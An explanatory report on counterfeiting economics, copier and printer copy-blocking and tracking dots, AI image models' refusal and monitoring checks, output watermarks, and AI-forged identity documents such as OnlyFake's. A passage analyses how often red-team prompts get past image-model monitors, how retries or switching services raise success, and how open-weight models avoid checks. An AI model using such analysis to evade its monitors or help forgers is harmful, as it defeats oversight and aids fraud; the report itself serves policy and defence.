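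A low counterfeiting rate may make people careless. Romania had fewer than 4 counterfeits per million notes when a gang began printing 100-leu notes on polymer in 2014, with a very good imitation of the clear window. Mitchell suggests that few Romanians inspected their notes because forgeries were so rare. The gang passed a few at a time in different places and fooled both shop cashiers and bank staff. Cash-processing centers noticed the fakes first. The gang had made about 17,000 notes by the time police closed the print shop in June 2020. Investigators found their suspects through a fingerprint on one of the fakes.

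## When forgery pays, and how often people check

What a forger gains when people are careless, as they were in Romania, also depends on what his notes cost to print and on the risk of arrest. A short formula puts these together:

gain per note = p × V − c − q × L

where p is the chance that someone accepts the note, V is its face value, c is the cost of printing it, q is the chance that passing it leads to the forger's arrest, and L is what an arrest costs him in fines, lost earnings and time in prison.

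Suppose a fake $20 bill costs $1 to make, passes 80 percent of the time and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an arrest that would cost the forger $5,000. On average, he gets $16 for the bill, spends $1 on printing and loses $5 to the risk of arrest, for a gain of $10. These numbers are invented to show which costs matter.

The forger also has to pay for his equipment, and the number of notes he needs to pass to recover that cost is

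break-even number = cost of equipment ÷ gain per note

Equipment costing $50,000 takes 5,000 notes to pay off, while a scanner and printer costing $300 take 30. Someone who passes 30 notes himself has about a 3 percent chance of being arrested, but if he passed 5,000, the chance would be more than 99 percent. A professional therefore has to sell his notes at a discount to other people who pass them. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) estimates that a fake $20 sells for at most $9.30 and a fake $100 for at most $35.70.

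Central banks try to raise the cost of the equipment forgers need. The Bank of Canada judges how hard a note is to copy partly by how much a forger must invest to get started, according to Keesing Technologies, a publisher on document security.

Checking, by contrast, reduces what a forger can expect to earn on each note. If it cuts the chance of passing a fake $20 from 80 percent to 30 percent, he can expect $6 per note. If he also spends $6 on each one, he gains nothing, however many he prints and however cheap his printer was. At the same cost per note, fake $100 notes would be profitable unless people caught at least 94 percent of them.

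### Forgers and verifiers respond to each other

People look harder when fakes are common, and forgers make better notes when people look harder, but the formula treats the chance of passing as fixed. The economists Quercioli and Smith built a model in which both sides choose their effort.

In the model, forgers decide whether to print and how good to make the notes. Better notes cost more to make but pass more often. Anyone can become a forger, so new ones keep entering until the expected profit, after accounting for the legal penalty, is zero.

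The people who receive notes cannot tell a forger from an honest customer. They choose how much effort to put into checking, and each tries to minimize

effort + k × (1 − s) × d × V

where k is the share of notes that are fake, s is the chance of spotting a fake and d is the chance that the next person or bank catches it. Someone who accepts a fake loses its value only if he misses it and the next person doesn't. The economists call this the hot potato game. It gives people more reason to check when others check too.

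In the model, forgery becomes profitable when people grow careless. More forgers then start printing, and the extra fakes give people a reason to be careful again. The number of fakes settles at the level that keeps people checking just carefully enough to leave forgers no profit.

It makes several predictions:

- People check high-value notes harder, and forgers make better copies of them.
- Fakes are rare among the lowest notes, which are not worth the risk, and among the very highest, which people examine closely.
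- Heavier penalties reduce forgery, but people respond by checking less.
- When checking gets easier, people spend less effort on it and still catch more fakes.
- When forging gets cheaper, fakes become more common and people check harder.

The economists compared the model with Secret Service data on 5.6 million seized and 8.5 million passed notes from 1995 to 2004, along with older totals and Canadian figures. Much of the data fits the model. For every million genuine notes, Americans accepted about 2 fake $1 notes a year, 19 fake $5s and 72 fake $20s. The rate did not fall for the largest US note, the $100, where it was 81, but the rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of that for the €200. Forgers used cheap digital methods for 81 percent of fake $5s and 43 percent of fake $100s.

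The best evidence of how often people check banknotes comes from the fakes that reach the Federal Reserve undetected. In the three years with data, its machines found a larger share of the fake $1s than of the fake $5s, and the share kept falling with each denomination up to the $50. Low-value fakes are the crudest and should be the easiest to catch, but they get that far because hardly anyone looks at them. The $100 breaks the pattern, which the economists attribute to banks missing good copies.

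The model also accounts for why the share of counterfeits seized fell from about 90 percent in 1970–85 to about 20 percent in 2000–2007, as home printers spread and made forging cheaper. Cheaper forging should also make people accept fakes more often, and over the longer run the acceptance rate rose by about 75 percent.

Other parts of Quercioli and Smith's model fit the evidence less well. Cheaper forging should also raise the quality of fakes, yet the great majority of fake $20s in the digital era have been crude. The rate at which Americans accepted fakes fell by about 40 percent between 2005 and 2023, while printers kept improving. Quercioli and Smith could explain the fall by saying that redesigned notes made checking easier, but a model that attributes rises to cheap copying and falls to easy checking is difficult to prove wrong.

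The British £1 coin's counterfeit rate of 2 to 3 percent is harder to explain, since the model predicts that the least valuable money is safe from forgery. The reason is probably that some forgers work at a larger scale than the model assumes. In the model, the lowest value worth forging is roughly the legal penalty divided by the number of fakes a forger can pass. Quercioli and Smith hold that number fixed, but a gang that can pass hundreds of thousands of coins risks very little per coin, which could make even a £1 coin worth forging.

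### Why people check too little

Checking a $20 note usually costs more than it saves. Judson estimates that the United States has one counterfeit for every 80,000 genuine notes, so a shop that never checks loses an average of 0.025 cents on each $20 note it takes. Three seconds of a cashier's time at $15 an hour cost 1.25 cents, fifty times as much. Quercioli and Smith infer from their data that the marginal cost of checking peaks at about a quarter of a cent, for the $100 note, which is enough to pay for 0.6 seconds of a cashier's time at the same wage.

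A shop deciding how often to check notes counts only its own gains and losses. Each check also lowers the forger's chance of passing his notes, which protects shops that never check, but the shop that does the checking gets only a small part of the benefit.

Central banks such as the Reserve Bank of Australia and the Bundesbank do not compensate victims of counterfeiting, so the loss falls on whoever holds a fake when it is identified, usually a retailer or service provider. People therefore have a reason to check a note before accepting it and a reason to avoid checking it afterward. Quercioli and Smith assume that nobody knowingly passes on a fake, which is a crime, but the clerk named Ike in 1846 was willing to do so.

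Australia once paid £4 for a forged £5 note. At that rate, the forger in the $20 example would get $16 for each note he handed in. If handing notes in was no riskier than shopping, the formula gives him a gain of $10 on each. He would make that gain even if every cashier refused his notes, so checking would no longer deter him.

Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021), in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, raise the better idea of having central banks circulate marked fakes and reward people who report them. If the bank pays only for its own fakes, forgers cannot collect rewards by reporting theirs. The legal obstacles are considerable, and a central bank may not want to be known for issuing counterfeits.

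### What people say they do

More than half of Australians rarely or never check their banknotes, and they are not unusual. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) reports a Dutch survey in which 70 percent of respondents said they had not deliberately checked a note in five years. Many people would not know what to look for. In the Netherlands, 69 percent of people know euro notes have a watermark, but only 6 percent know what it shows.

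In the Reserve Bank of Australia's surveys, people thought they were unlikely to receive a fake and trusted the system to remove them. These beliefs hardly changed between 2014 and 2021, although counterfeiting peaked in 2015 and then fell by two-thirds. This fits poorly with Quercioli and Smith's model, in which verifiers adjust to the number of fakes. People seem to respond to news and personal experience. Nguyen and Francis (2019), in *Confidence in Australian Banknotes*, found that people who had come across a counterfeit thought the risk was higher. When the media reported more incidents, the public handed in more genuine notes that they had mistaken for fakes.

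Shops can avoid checking a note by refusing it. When counterfeit Canadian $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11 percent of merchants stopped taking $100s, according to the National Research Council. At that rate, accepting a $100 note unchecked costs a shop roughly 3 cents on average, far less than the profit on most sales it would lose by refusing. The council treated the response as psychological and out of proportion to the threat. But forgers concentrate on busy shops in big cities, so some of these merchants probably faced a much higher risk than average. The Bank of Canada warned retailers in a leaflet that forgers could take a refusal of large notes as a sign that nobody there checked notes of any value.

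Forgers look for places where people don't check. The Bundesbank's *Volume of counterfeits in Germany up again* reports that the number of fake notes found in Germany rose by 28 percent in 2024 while losses fell by 12 percent, because forgers were turning to simple copies of low-value notes. Its examples of simple counterfeits in 2026 include notes marked "MovieMoney" and "Prop copy". In Australia some forgers now use fake notes to buy phones and bicycles from private sellers they meet through online marketplaces. These cases made up only 1.4 percent of the counterfeits found, but the number was growing, and a seller who fails to check once may accept a whole bundle of fakes.

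### What people can do when asked

Central banks have also tested how well people find fakes when they try. *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016), a joint project of the Dutch central bank and the Bundesbank, is the largest of these studies. In it, 250 consumers and 261 cashiers in the two countries each sorted 200 notes by hand, including 20 counterfeits that had come out of circulation. The table compares the results with those of earlier tests that the study cites. The hit rate is the share of fakes people caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine notes they wrongly rejected.

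| Test | Participants | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada, 2004 | Consumers, some trained partway through | 69% | 16% |
| Dutch central bank, 2006 | Consumers without training | 83% | 18% |
| Dutch central bank and Bundesbank, 2014–15 | Consumers | 79% | 8.3% |
| Dutch central bank and Bundesbank, 2014–15 | Cashiers | 88% | 4.8% |

If shops achieved these scores, forging $20 notes would not pay. The forger in the example would lose $3.60 on each note if cashiers caught 88 percent of them.

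Shops do not catch fakes at the rate the participants did, partly because of false alarms. If cashiers rejected 4.8 percent of genuine notes in a country where one note in 80,000 was fake, they would turn away about 4,400 genuine notes for every fake they caught. A shop that takes 120 notes a day, the average that van der Horst and colleagues cite for retailers, would receive a fake about once in two years and refuse genuine notes from about six honest customers a day. Quercioli and Smith leave out false alarms by assuming that nobody ever mistakes a genuine note for a fake. A real cashier has to be much more reluctant to reject a note than the participants were, and so will miss many more fakes.

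The participants also knew that every stack of 40 notes contained at least one counterfeit. People miss things more often when they are rare. In one laboratory study that the 2020 paper cites, searchers missed targets more than four times as often when targets appeared in 1 percent of trials as when they appeared in half. Checks are also quick. Consumers in the joint study took an average of 6.3 seconds per note, and most Dutch cashiers decide within three.

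Telling people to expect more fakes affects how suspicious they are more than how well they can spot a fake. In the 2021 experiment, 422 Dutch participants looked at pictures of euro notes for one second each. Half the notes always had a counterfeit feature, but the researchers told participants that the share would be a third, a half or two-thirds. Those expecting more fakes caught more of them but also rejected more genuine notes, and they were not clearly better at telling the two apart. A repeat with 66 students, who could look for as long as they liked, did find some improvement.

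Clean banknotes had a similar effect in the joint study. Cashiers who sorted cleaner notes found about one more fake in 20, but they also rejected more genuine notes. People were most suspicious of genuine notes that looked brand new, and rejected 14.7 percent of them.

Touch helps more. To score people on hits and false alarms together, researchers use a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

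where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who is guessing scores 0, and one researcher in the field treats 1.25 as reasonably good. In the 2020 experiments members of the public scored about 0.9 after seeing a picture of a note for half a second, and looking for longer did not reliably improve that. When they could also handle the note, they scored about 1.8 in roughly a second and 2.4 when they had up to ten seconds. Tests for the Bank of Canada agree, with hit rates of 74 percent by touch alone, 87 percent by sight alone and 92 percent with both.

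The forger's chance of passing a note therefore depends on how often people check as well as on how good they are at it:

p = 1 − (share of notes checked × hit rate)

The next table puts the cashiers' hit rate of 88 percent into the example of the $20 note.

| Share of notes checked | Chance of passing | Gain per note | Notes to pay off $300 | Notes to pay off $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $14.00 | 22 | 3,572 |
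| A quarter | 78% | $9.60 | 32 | 5,209 |
| Half | 56% | $5.20 | 58 | 9,616 |
| Three-quarters | 34% | $0.80 | 375 | 62,500 |
| Four-fifths | 30% | less than zero | never | never |

To make forgery unprofitable on their own, cashiers would have to check about four notes in five as carefully as in the experiment. If they check half, a forger with a home printer still makes his money back in a weekend. Less frequent checking still helps, because it makes a printing press much harder to pay off.

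### When copying costs almost nothing

Making the printing free adds only $1 to the forger's $10 gain, since a fake note already costs far less than its face value. The share of notes that must be accepted for him to break even falls from 30 percent to 25 percent. Cheap equipment matters more, because a forger who spends nothing on it profits from his first note, so people who would never have bought a press can try forgery once. Casual forgery spread this way in the 1990s.

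Even when copying is free, counterfeiting can stay limited because the risk of arrest is unchanged. The formula then reduces to comparing p × V with q × L, so forgery pays when the money a fake is likely to bring in exceeds the likely loss from being caught. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to pass a note. In the example, someone who spends 15 minutes passing each fake $20 earns $11 for it, or $44 an hour, and has to go somewhere new each time. In Quercioli and Smith's model, more fakes would also make people check harder, which would drive out some of the new forgers.

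A forged pay stub takes seconds to send as a file, and the likely penalty is only a rejected application. With so little effort and risk, even a small chance of success makes forgery worthwhile. Suppose an applicant sends a fake stub to 20 landlords, each of whom independently has a 90 percent chance of catching it. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If each landlord had a 99 percent chance of catching it, this would fall to 18 percent. If landlords reported fakes, and police or credit agencies acted on the reports, each attempt would again be risky for the forger.

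Landlords, however, have much more reason to check than cashiers do. If one applicant in a hundred sends a fake pay stub, and each one who gets in costs the landlord $10,000 in unpaid rent, a check that catches them all is worth up to $100 per applicant. Calling the employer costs much less.

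## Copiers and AI models that refuse to copy

Cashiers don't check enough notes to make forgery unprofitable, so central banks have also tried to stop ordinary equipment from producing forgeries. They worked with manufacturers to develop two ways to block copying. Color copiers recognize a ring pattern, and imaging software, printers and scanners recognize a digital watermark. AI companies now face a harder version of the same task, because an image model can draw a document without copying one.

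### Rings for copiers

Since about 1996 many countries have printed a pattern of five small rings on their banknotes. A color copier that detects the pattern will not copy the page. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, found the rings in 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not reproduce banknotes. Kuhn (2002), in *The EURion Constellation*, describes rings a millimeter across, usually yellow, on pound, mark and euro notes. He named the pattern after the constellation Orion and EUR, the currency code for the euro.

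The rings replaced an older defense, fine patterns that came out distorted in low-resolution copies. Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, a poster from the same laboratory, explains that modern copiers are sharp enough to reproduce these patterns without the distortion.

Designers often disguise the rings. On the Bank of England's old £20 note with the composer Edward Elgar, they are the heads of musical notes. On some US notes, they are the zeros in tiny yellow numbers that repeat the note's value. A 1994 patent application suggests that Omron, a Japanese electronics company, invented the pattern, which central banks hardly ever mention.

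### The Counterfeit Deterrence System

A copier that recognizes rings can't stop someone from counterfeiting with a scanner and a home computer. In May 2000, the heads of the G10 central banks authorized the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) to work on a system to deter counterfeiting on personal computers. This is according to *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), where central bankers meet. According to Mitchell, in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, the group grew out of a committee those central banks set up in the early 1990s to study color copiers and scanners.

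The group announced the result, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, in March 2004. The core technology came from Digimarc, an American company that makes digital watermarks, which are faint patterns in artwork that people do not notice but software can detect. When a protected program finds one in an image, it stops, shows a message saying that it does not support unauthorized processing of banknotes, and directs the user to a website with the rules on reproducing money.

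Adobe built the system into Photoshop and Jasc built it into Paint Shop Pro, and makers of home inkjet printers and scanners adopted it too. BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) says the manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, recognizing the harm that counterfeits do to their customers. The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery* reports that the European Central Bank was pressing for EU rules that would require manufacturers and importers to include the system. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* still calls adoption voluntary, but notes that several countries are considering legislation or import restrictions.

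The central banks asked Adobe not to publicize the feature, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). A Photoshop user soon noticed it and contacted the Associated Press. An internal Bank of Canada memo, *Media Enquiry regarding CDS* (2004), records the conversation that followed. The bank's representative talked about counterfeiting trends but declined to discuss the technology, the participating companies or the share of equipment that had it.

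According to Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency*, even the programmers who built the system into their products did not know how it recognized a banknote. The central banks supplied the detection code as a finished module. They presumably kept the method secret because a forger who knows exactly what the software detects can work out how to avoid it. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how good the system is.

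Central banks evidently still think counterfeit deterrence technology is worth paying for. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) says it has grown from 27 members in 2004 to 36. According to Digimarc's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company's contract with the central banks runs to the end of 2029 and brought in 41 percent of its revenue in 2025.

### How much the blocks helped

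The National Research Council's 2006 study rated the Counterfeit Deterrence System highly against hobbyists, low against petty criminals, and of no value against professionals and states. Hobbyists and petty criminals use much the same machines, so the ratings must differ because petty criminals are more persistent. The committee also warned that a badly made block on copying could interfere with the equipment's normal work.

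These ratings came from reasoning about each kind of forger, and the evidence on actual counterfeits is mixed. Forgers used copiers and printers to make $6 million to $8 million in fake dollars in 1992, nearly all of it on copiers. In fiscal 2005 the Secret Service recorded $2.9 million made on color copiers and laser printers, compared with $35.8 million made on inkjets. Price explains this shift better than copy blocking does. An inkjet printer cost far less than a copier, and the United States did not begin adding the rings until its Series 2004 notes, with none on the $100 until Series 2009.

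Canada is a harder test, because all its notes issued since 2001 have the rings and its central bank helped run the CBCDG. In 2014, a decade after the Counterfeit Deterrence System came out, counterfeiters still used inkjet and laser printers to make nearly all the counterfeits that police recorded there. Determined users found ways past the blocks early on. Murdoch's experiments showed that the software sometimes failed to recognize a banknote.

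These figures do not include people who gave up when the copier refused, because nobody records notes that were never made. A block that a criminal could defeat in a few hours might well be enough to stop the office worker the 1993 committee worried about.

Copy blocking suited banknotes for three reasons. A few large companies made most of the equipment and were willing to cooperate. Central banks could put a mark on every new note they printed. The machines had to recognize only a few designs, which ordinary customers had little reason to copy. Some graphic designers complained that Photoshop got in the way of lawful work, but central banks could address this by supplying approved images.

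### How well image models refuse

The companies behind the leading image models can cooperate as Xerox and Adobe did, and they can block copying more flexibly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes several checks. A language model refuses requests that break the company's rules. A separate monitoring model then examines the prompt and any uploaded picture, and examines the finished image before the user sees it.

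A monitor like this can recognize a passport by its appearance, much as a person would, so the genuine document doesn't need a special mark. It can also consider what the user seems to want. But it flags some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones, whereas a copier that finds the rings is almost certainly right.

OpenAI tests the checks with prompts its staff designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives the results for the main model in ChatGPT Images 2.5. The last column, calculated for this report, shows blocked requests as a share of all requests that were either blocked or produced a forbidden image.

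| Type of request | Blocked | Forbidden image shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| All types | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

In the remaining cases, the model produced a harmless image. Forged documents presumably fall under wrongdoing, the category where the checks did worst. The sample is small, though, since the percentages imply about 245 prompts, of which seven produced a forbidden image. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the prompts asked for documents, or give separate figures for identity cards, receipts or bank statements.

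A forger can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 2.86 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0286)^20 = 44 percent

Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will probably block a similar one. A company can also suspend users who keep trying, as OpenAI does with those who seek help with biological weapons. Still, a 1 percent failure rate would let through far more attempts on a service with hundreds of millions of users than on a copier in one office.

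Checks on finished images can catch most of the forbidden images a model produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test in which the model's standard mode produced 685 forbidden images in 3,112 attempts. The check on prompts would have caught 77 percent of them, the check on images 87 percent, and the two together 96 percent, leaving 27.

Other companies' models refuse at very different rates. The best comparison, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), covers copyrighted and trademarked material instead of documents. It found that Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 66 percent of one group of requests, OpenAI's older GPT Image 1 refused 37 percent, and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused 18 percent. If refusals for identity documents vary as much, a forger turned away by one service can try another.

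*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends that AI providers block document forgery specifically, vet customers who build high-risk products on their models, and disclose which categories of refusal they have tested. It also recommends testing cheap, high-volume models as thoroughly as flagship models, because low prices let a forger refine an image over many attempts.

### Models that anyone can run

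The service that hosts the model runs all these checks, so someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can run it on their own computer without them. The developer can train the model to avoid some images, but nobody monitors the requests or inspects the results. The developer also cannot withdraw downloaded copies or fix weaknesses it later finds in them.

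AI models that anyone can download are good enough to be useful to forgers. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 27,000 AI-made document images, built with 13 generation and editing methods to test detection software. In a smaller pilot, the researchers started from 545 photographs of real documents, including receipts and tickets, and made AI versions with models such as FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, both of which anyone can download. A forger could use these models in the same way.

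Identity documents seem to have been harder to forge. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (January 2026) tested open and commercial models on written requests for identity documents from several jurisdictions. The results consistently looked unrealistic or did not match the real documents. Several models put bears on California driver's licenses, apparently because the state flag has one. The paper did not test editing a picture of a real license. Image models have also improved a good deal since then, so newer ones may work for forgers who were held back only by poor image quality.

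Some equipment also lacked copy blocking for banknotes, but a forger who got around the blocking still had to print the notes and pass them. Someone who gets a convincing image from an open model may be able to upload it without printing anything. They don't need to be skilled with the software either, because others can run the model and sell the images, as the online service OnlyFake did with pictures of identity cards.

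### Receipts have no standard design

Copiers could protect a currency by recognizing a mark that the central bank had put on its banknotes. Shops put no such mark on their receipts, and most employers put none on their pay stubs. Some documents can carry one. In December 2025, victims of a data breach at Harvard Pilgrim, a US health insurer, received settlement cheques printed with the same rings as banknotes. But there is no realistic way to persuade every restaurant to do the same.

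Marks on real receipts would not solve the problem, because an image model can draw a new receipt without being given a picture of a real one. The monitoring model has to rely on appearance, which is difficult because receipts have thousands of layouts and a forger can invent the shop.

An image's appearance does not reveal its purpose either. Someone who asks for a restaurant receipt for $84.20 may want to cheat an employer, make a prop for a film or design a template for their own restaurant, and the image could be identical in each case. When people noticed in March 2025 that ChatGPT could make realistic receipts, OpenAI defended allowing it, citing creative freedom and saying that fake receipts could help teach financial literacy. Its rules prohibited using the receipts for fraud, but the company usually cannot see how people use them.

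Identity documents are better suited to blocking than receipts. Governments issue them in a limited number of designs, and hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a realistic passport page in a stranger's name, so a company that refused every such request would annoy few customers. Refusing every receipt would annoy many people with honest reasons for asking, which is probably why the protection for receipts is weaker.

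### Tracking dots

Some equipment has a second defense, which allows the copy but makes it traceable. Many color laser printers and copiers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, barely visible to the naked eye. Xerox developed the idea in the mid-1980s to calm fears that people would use its color copiers to counterfeit money. The public learned of the dots only in 2004, when Dutch authorities used them to track counterfeiters.

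In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital civil liberties group, broke one version of the code using test pages it had asked supporters to send in. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the dots printed by Xerox DocuColor machines encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The Secret Service admitted making a deal with selected manufacturers and said it used the information only to investigate counterfeiting.

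EFF objected that no law prevented other uses of the dots. They are on every page, including political leaflets, so a government could also read them to find a dissident. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a secret US intelligence document with its dots intact, and some security experts think the dots helped identify the leaker, Reality Winner. Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden later examined 106 printer models, found four coding schemes, and released software that protects whistleblowers by making the dots unreadable.

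Central banks have distanced their Counterfeit Deterrence System from this dispute. The CBCDG says that the system cannot track anyone and that independent tests confirm this, and it denies having developed the dots.

The dots can reveal that an item is forged as well as who forged it. In 2025, collectors examined Pokémon cards that a grading company had certified as prototypes from 1995 and 1996, and found that many had dots giving a printing date in 2024.

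### Marks on AI output

AI companies have begun adding the equivalent of tracking dots to their images. One of the two methods OpenAI uses is C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. The software attaches a digitally signed statement of origin to the file. A screenshot doesn't include the statement because it isn't part of the picture itself, and many websites remove such data when people upload images.

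The other method is an invisible watermark, a slight change to the image itself that can survive the loss of the attached data. In April OpenAI was using a watermark that its own staff could check with an internal tool. That doesn't help a landlord, who needs a detector to read the watermark. By September OpenAI had adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. If two of the largest makers of image models use the same watermark, one public detector could cover both.

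Printer dots identify one machine, which police can connect to a buyer. A C2PA statement or AI watermark generally identifies the company whose model made the image, and the company may know which account requested it. These AI marks threaten privacy less than a serial number on every page does, but they also help police less. They are enough for a verifier who only needs to know that a bank statement came from an image model.

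### Laws that require marks

The manufacturers of copiers and printers marked their output under private arrangements with governments. With AI, lawmakers are making marks compulsory and public.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-made. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this rule from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. The rule covers open-source systems but exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in. A tool that changed the balance on a bank statement would probably not be exempt.

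California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The law covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer the public a free tool to detect the disclosure. The tool must not reveal personal information, which addresses part of EFF's objection to the printer dots. Starting in January 2027, the law also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping these marks from uploaded files.

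California's rule doesn't cover text, so a pay stub that a chatbot writes as a text document needs no mark. Neither law does much to stop a forger who runs an open model at home. The model's developer may have to build in marking, but the forger controls the software and can turn the marking off.

### What a missing mark proves

EFF tested dozens of printers and found no tracking dots on pages from some of them, including every Samsung model it tried. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* cautions that this does not prove the pages are unmarked, since a printer could use a code that nobody recognizes yet. An image that shows no AI mark could likewise still be AI-generated, because the forger may have used a model that adds none, the mark may have been lost, or the verifier may have the wrong detector.

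How much a missing mark should reassure a landlord depends on how many marks survive. If a share f of the documents he receives are AI-made, and a share m of those still have a mark he can detect, then the chance that an unmarked document is AI-made is

f × (1 − m) ÷ (f × (1 − m) + 1 − f)

Suppose that 5 percent of the pay stubs he receives are AI-made. If 90 percent of those have a detectable mark, an unmarked stub has only a 0.5 percent chance of being AI-made. If 10 percent do, the chance is 4.5 percent, so the check has barely lowered it. The share of forgers' stubs with a detectable mark is probably closer to 10 percent, because forgers can choose their tools. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* asks companies to publish how often their marks survive, but those figures would describe ordinary users better than forgers.

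A document without a mark could also be a fake that someone made without AI, such as a payslip from an ordinary image editor or payroll program.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none. It shows that an AI system made or edited the image, but not that anyone meant to deceive. An applicant might have used a chatbot to straighten a crooked photograph of a real pay stub. A landlord who finds a mark should not accept the image alone, but he can ask the applicant for the original file or call the employer.

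## Forged documents made with generative AI

A passport's watermark, raised printing and hologram protect a bank only if someone at the bank handles the passport. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges let new customers send a scan or photo instead, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York explains in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026). Nobody can feel the printing or tilt the hologram in a photo, so a forger who once needed the right paper, ink and foil now needs only a convincing picture.

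### Why a picture became enough

Banks closed branches as customers moved online, and cryptocurrency exchanges never had any, according to *Can Deepfakes Bypass Online ID Verifications?* (2024), an analysis by the security company Intel 471. The law still requires both to establish who their customers are, under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. They usually ask for photos of the front and back of an identity card, and some also want a selfie or a short video.

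Remote checks removed other obstacles too. Someone who bought a counterfeit driver's license used to wait for it in the mail, where the authorities might intercept it. A picture of one arrives in minutes, and the buyer can use it without facing anyone. Some websites tried to keep part of the physical check by asking for a photo of the card lying on a table or floor. Forgery services responded by offering pictures with those backgrounds.

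Pay stubs and receipts lost much less protection against forgery, because they had hardly any security features. The change is that fake images of them now cost very little to make.

### OnlyFake

Yuriy Nazarenko started by forging passports in his grandfather's apartment in Ukraine. He told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that a good fake took up to a week of editing by hand, and he sometimes worked more than 12 hours at a stretch. Reusable templates helped, but the work was still slow, so he built a website that put the customer's details into a template automatically. He added generative AI when it became widely available.

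Since February 2021, Intel 471 had been following a forger who was probably Nazarenko. At that time he claimed to have a team of six and more than 300 templates. The team made a physical card for each order and photographed it, but by 2023 his service produced the picture directly. According to Antipov's *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (2026), he collected his templates by paying for high-quality scans of real identity documents, especially American ones.

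The website OnlyFake sold pictures of fake driver's licenses from all 50 US states and fake passports from about 56 other countries. They cost about $15 each, with discounts for packages of up to 1,000. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* describes how a journalist used one in February 2024 to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Former OKX employees later said that the exchange tightened its checks as a result.

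Nazarenko expected to be arrested immediately, so he destroyed his laptop and bought a new phone. OnlyFake disappeared, then returned at a new address with a warning not to use the images illegally. Biometric Update's *Au10tix researchers discover relaunched fake ID generation site OnlyFake* reports that the new site offered 1,000 documents for $1,500, or $1.50 each.

A panel of United Nations experts also wrote to Nazarenko that February. The panel said North Korean IT workers were using his documents to get freelance jobs under false names. He refused to give the panel the information it wanted. FBI agents began buying from the site in May 2024 and received fake US passports, driver's licenses and a Social Security card. Nazarenko sold false identities for opening exchange accounts, and he had cashed out his earnings through an exchange account in his own name.

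Romania extradited the creator of the OnlyFake website to the United States in September 2025. In February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud with identification documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. In June a judge decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. The immigration service held him for two more months and deported him in August. In an interview published in November, he admitted that he used to excuse the sales by holding buyers responsible for how they used the documents.

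Prosecutors say customers generated at least 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024, but the true number is probably much higher. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in $150,000, and Nazarenko forfeited $1.2 million. Earning that much would take 80,000 documents at full price, and more at bulk prices, although a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency that customers paid with could explain part of the difference. Nazarenko's claim that the service could make up to 20,000 documents a day was advertising, so it is weak evidence of how many it actually made.

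Nobody has published a count of how many of these documents got through a check.

### What AI added to the templates

OnlyFake, which advertised "neural networks", became the standard example of AI forgery, but 404 Media found no evidence in 2024 that it used generative AI. The forensics researcher Hany Farid suspected that it simply placed customers' photos into ready-made templates, which matches what Intel 471 had seen since 2021. Resistant AI, which sells software for detecting forged documents, concludes in *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud* that AI may have supplied portraits and signatures while templates supplied the rest. Antipov's account of the 2026 interview is similar, with AI producing faces and backgrounds. Prosecutors did not mention AI when they announced the guilty plea.

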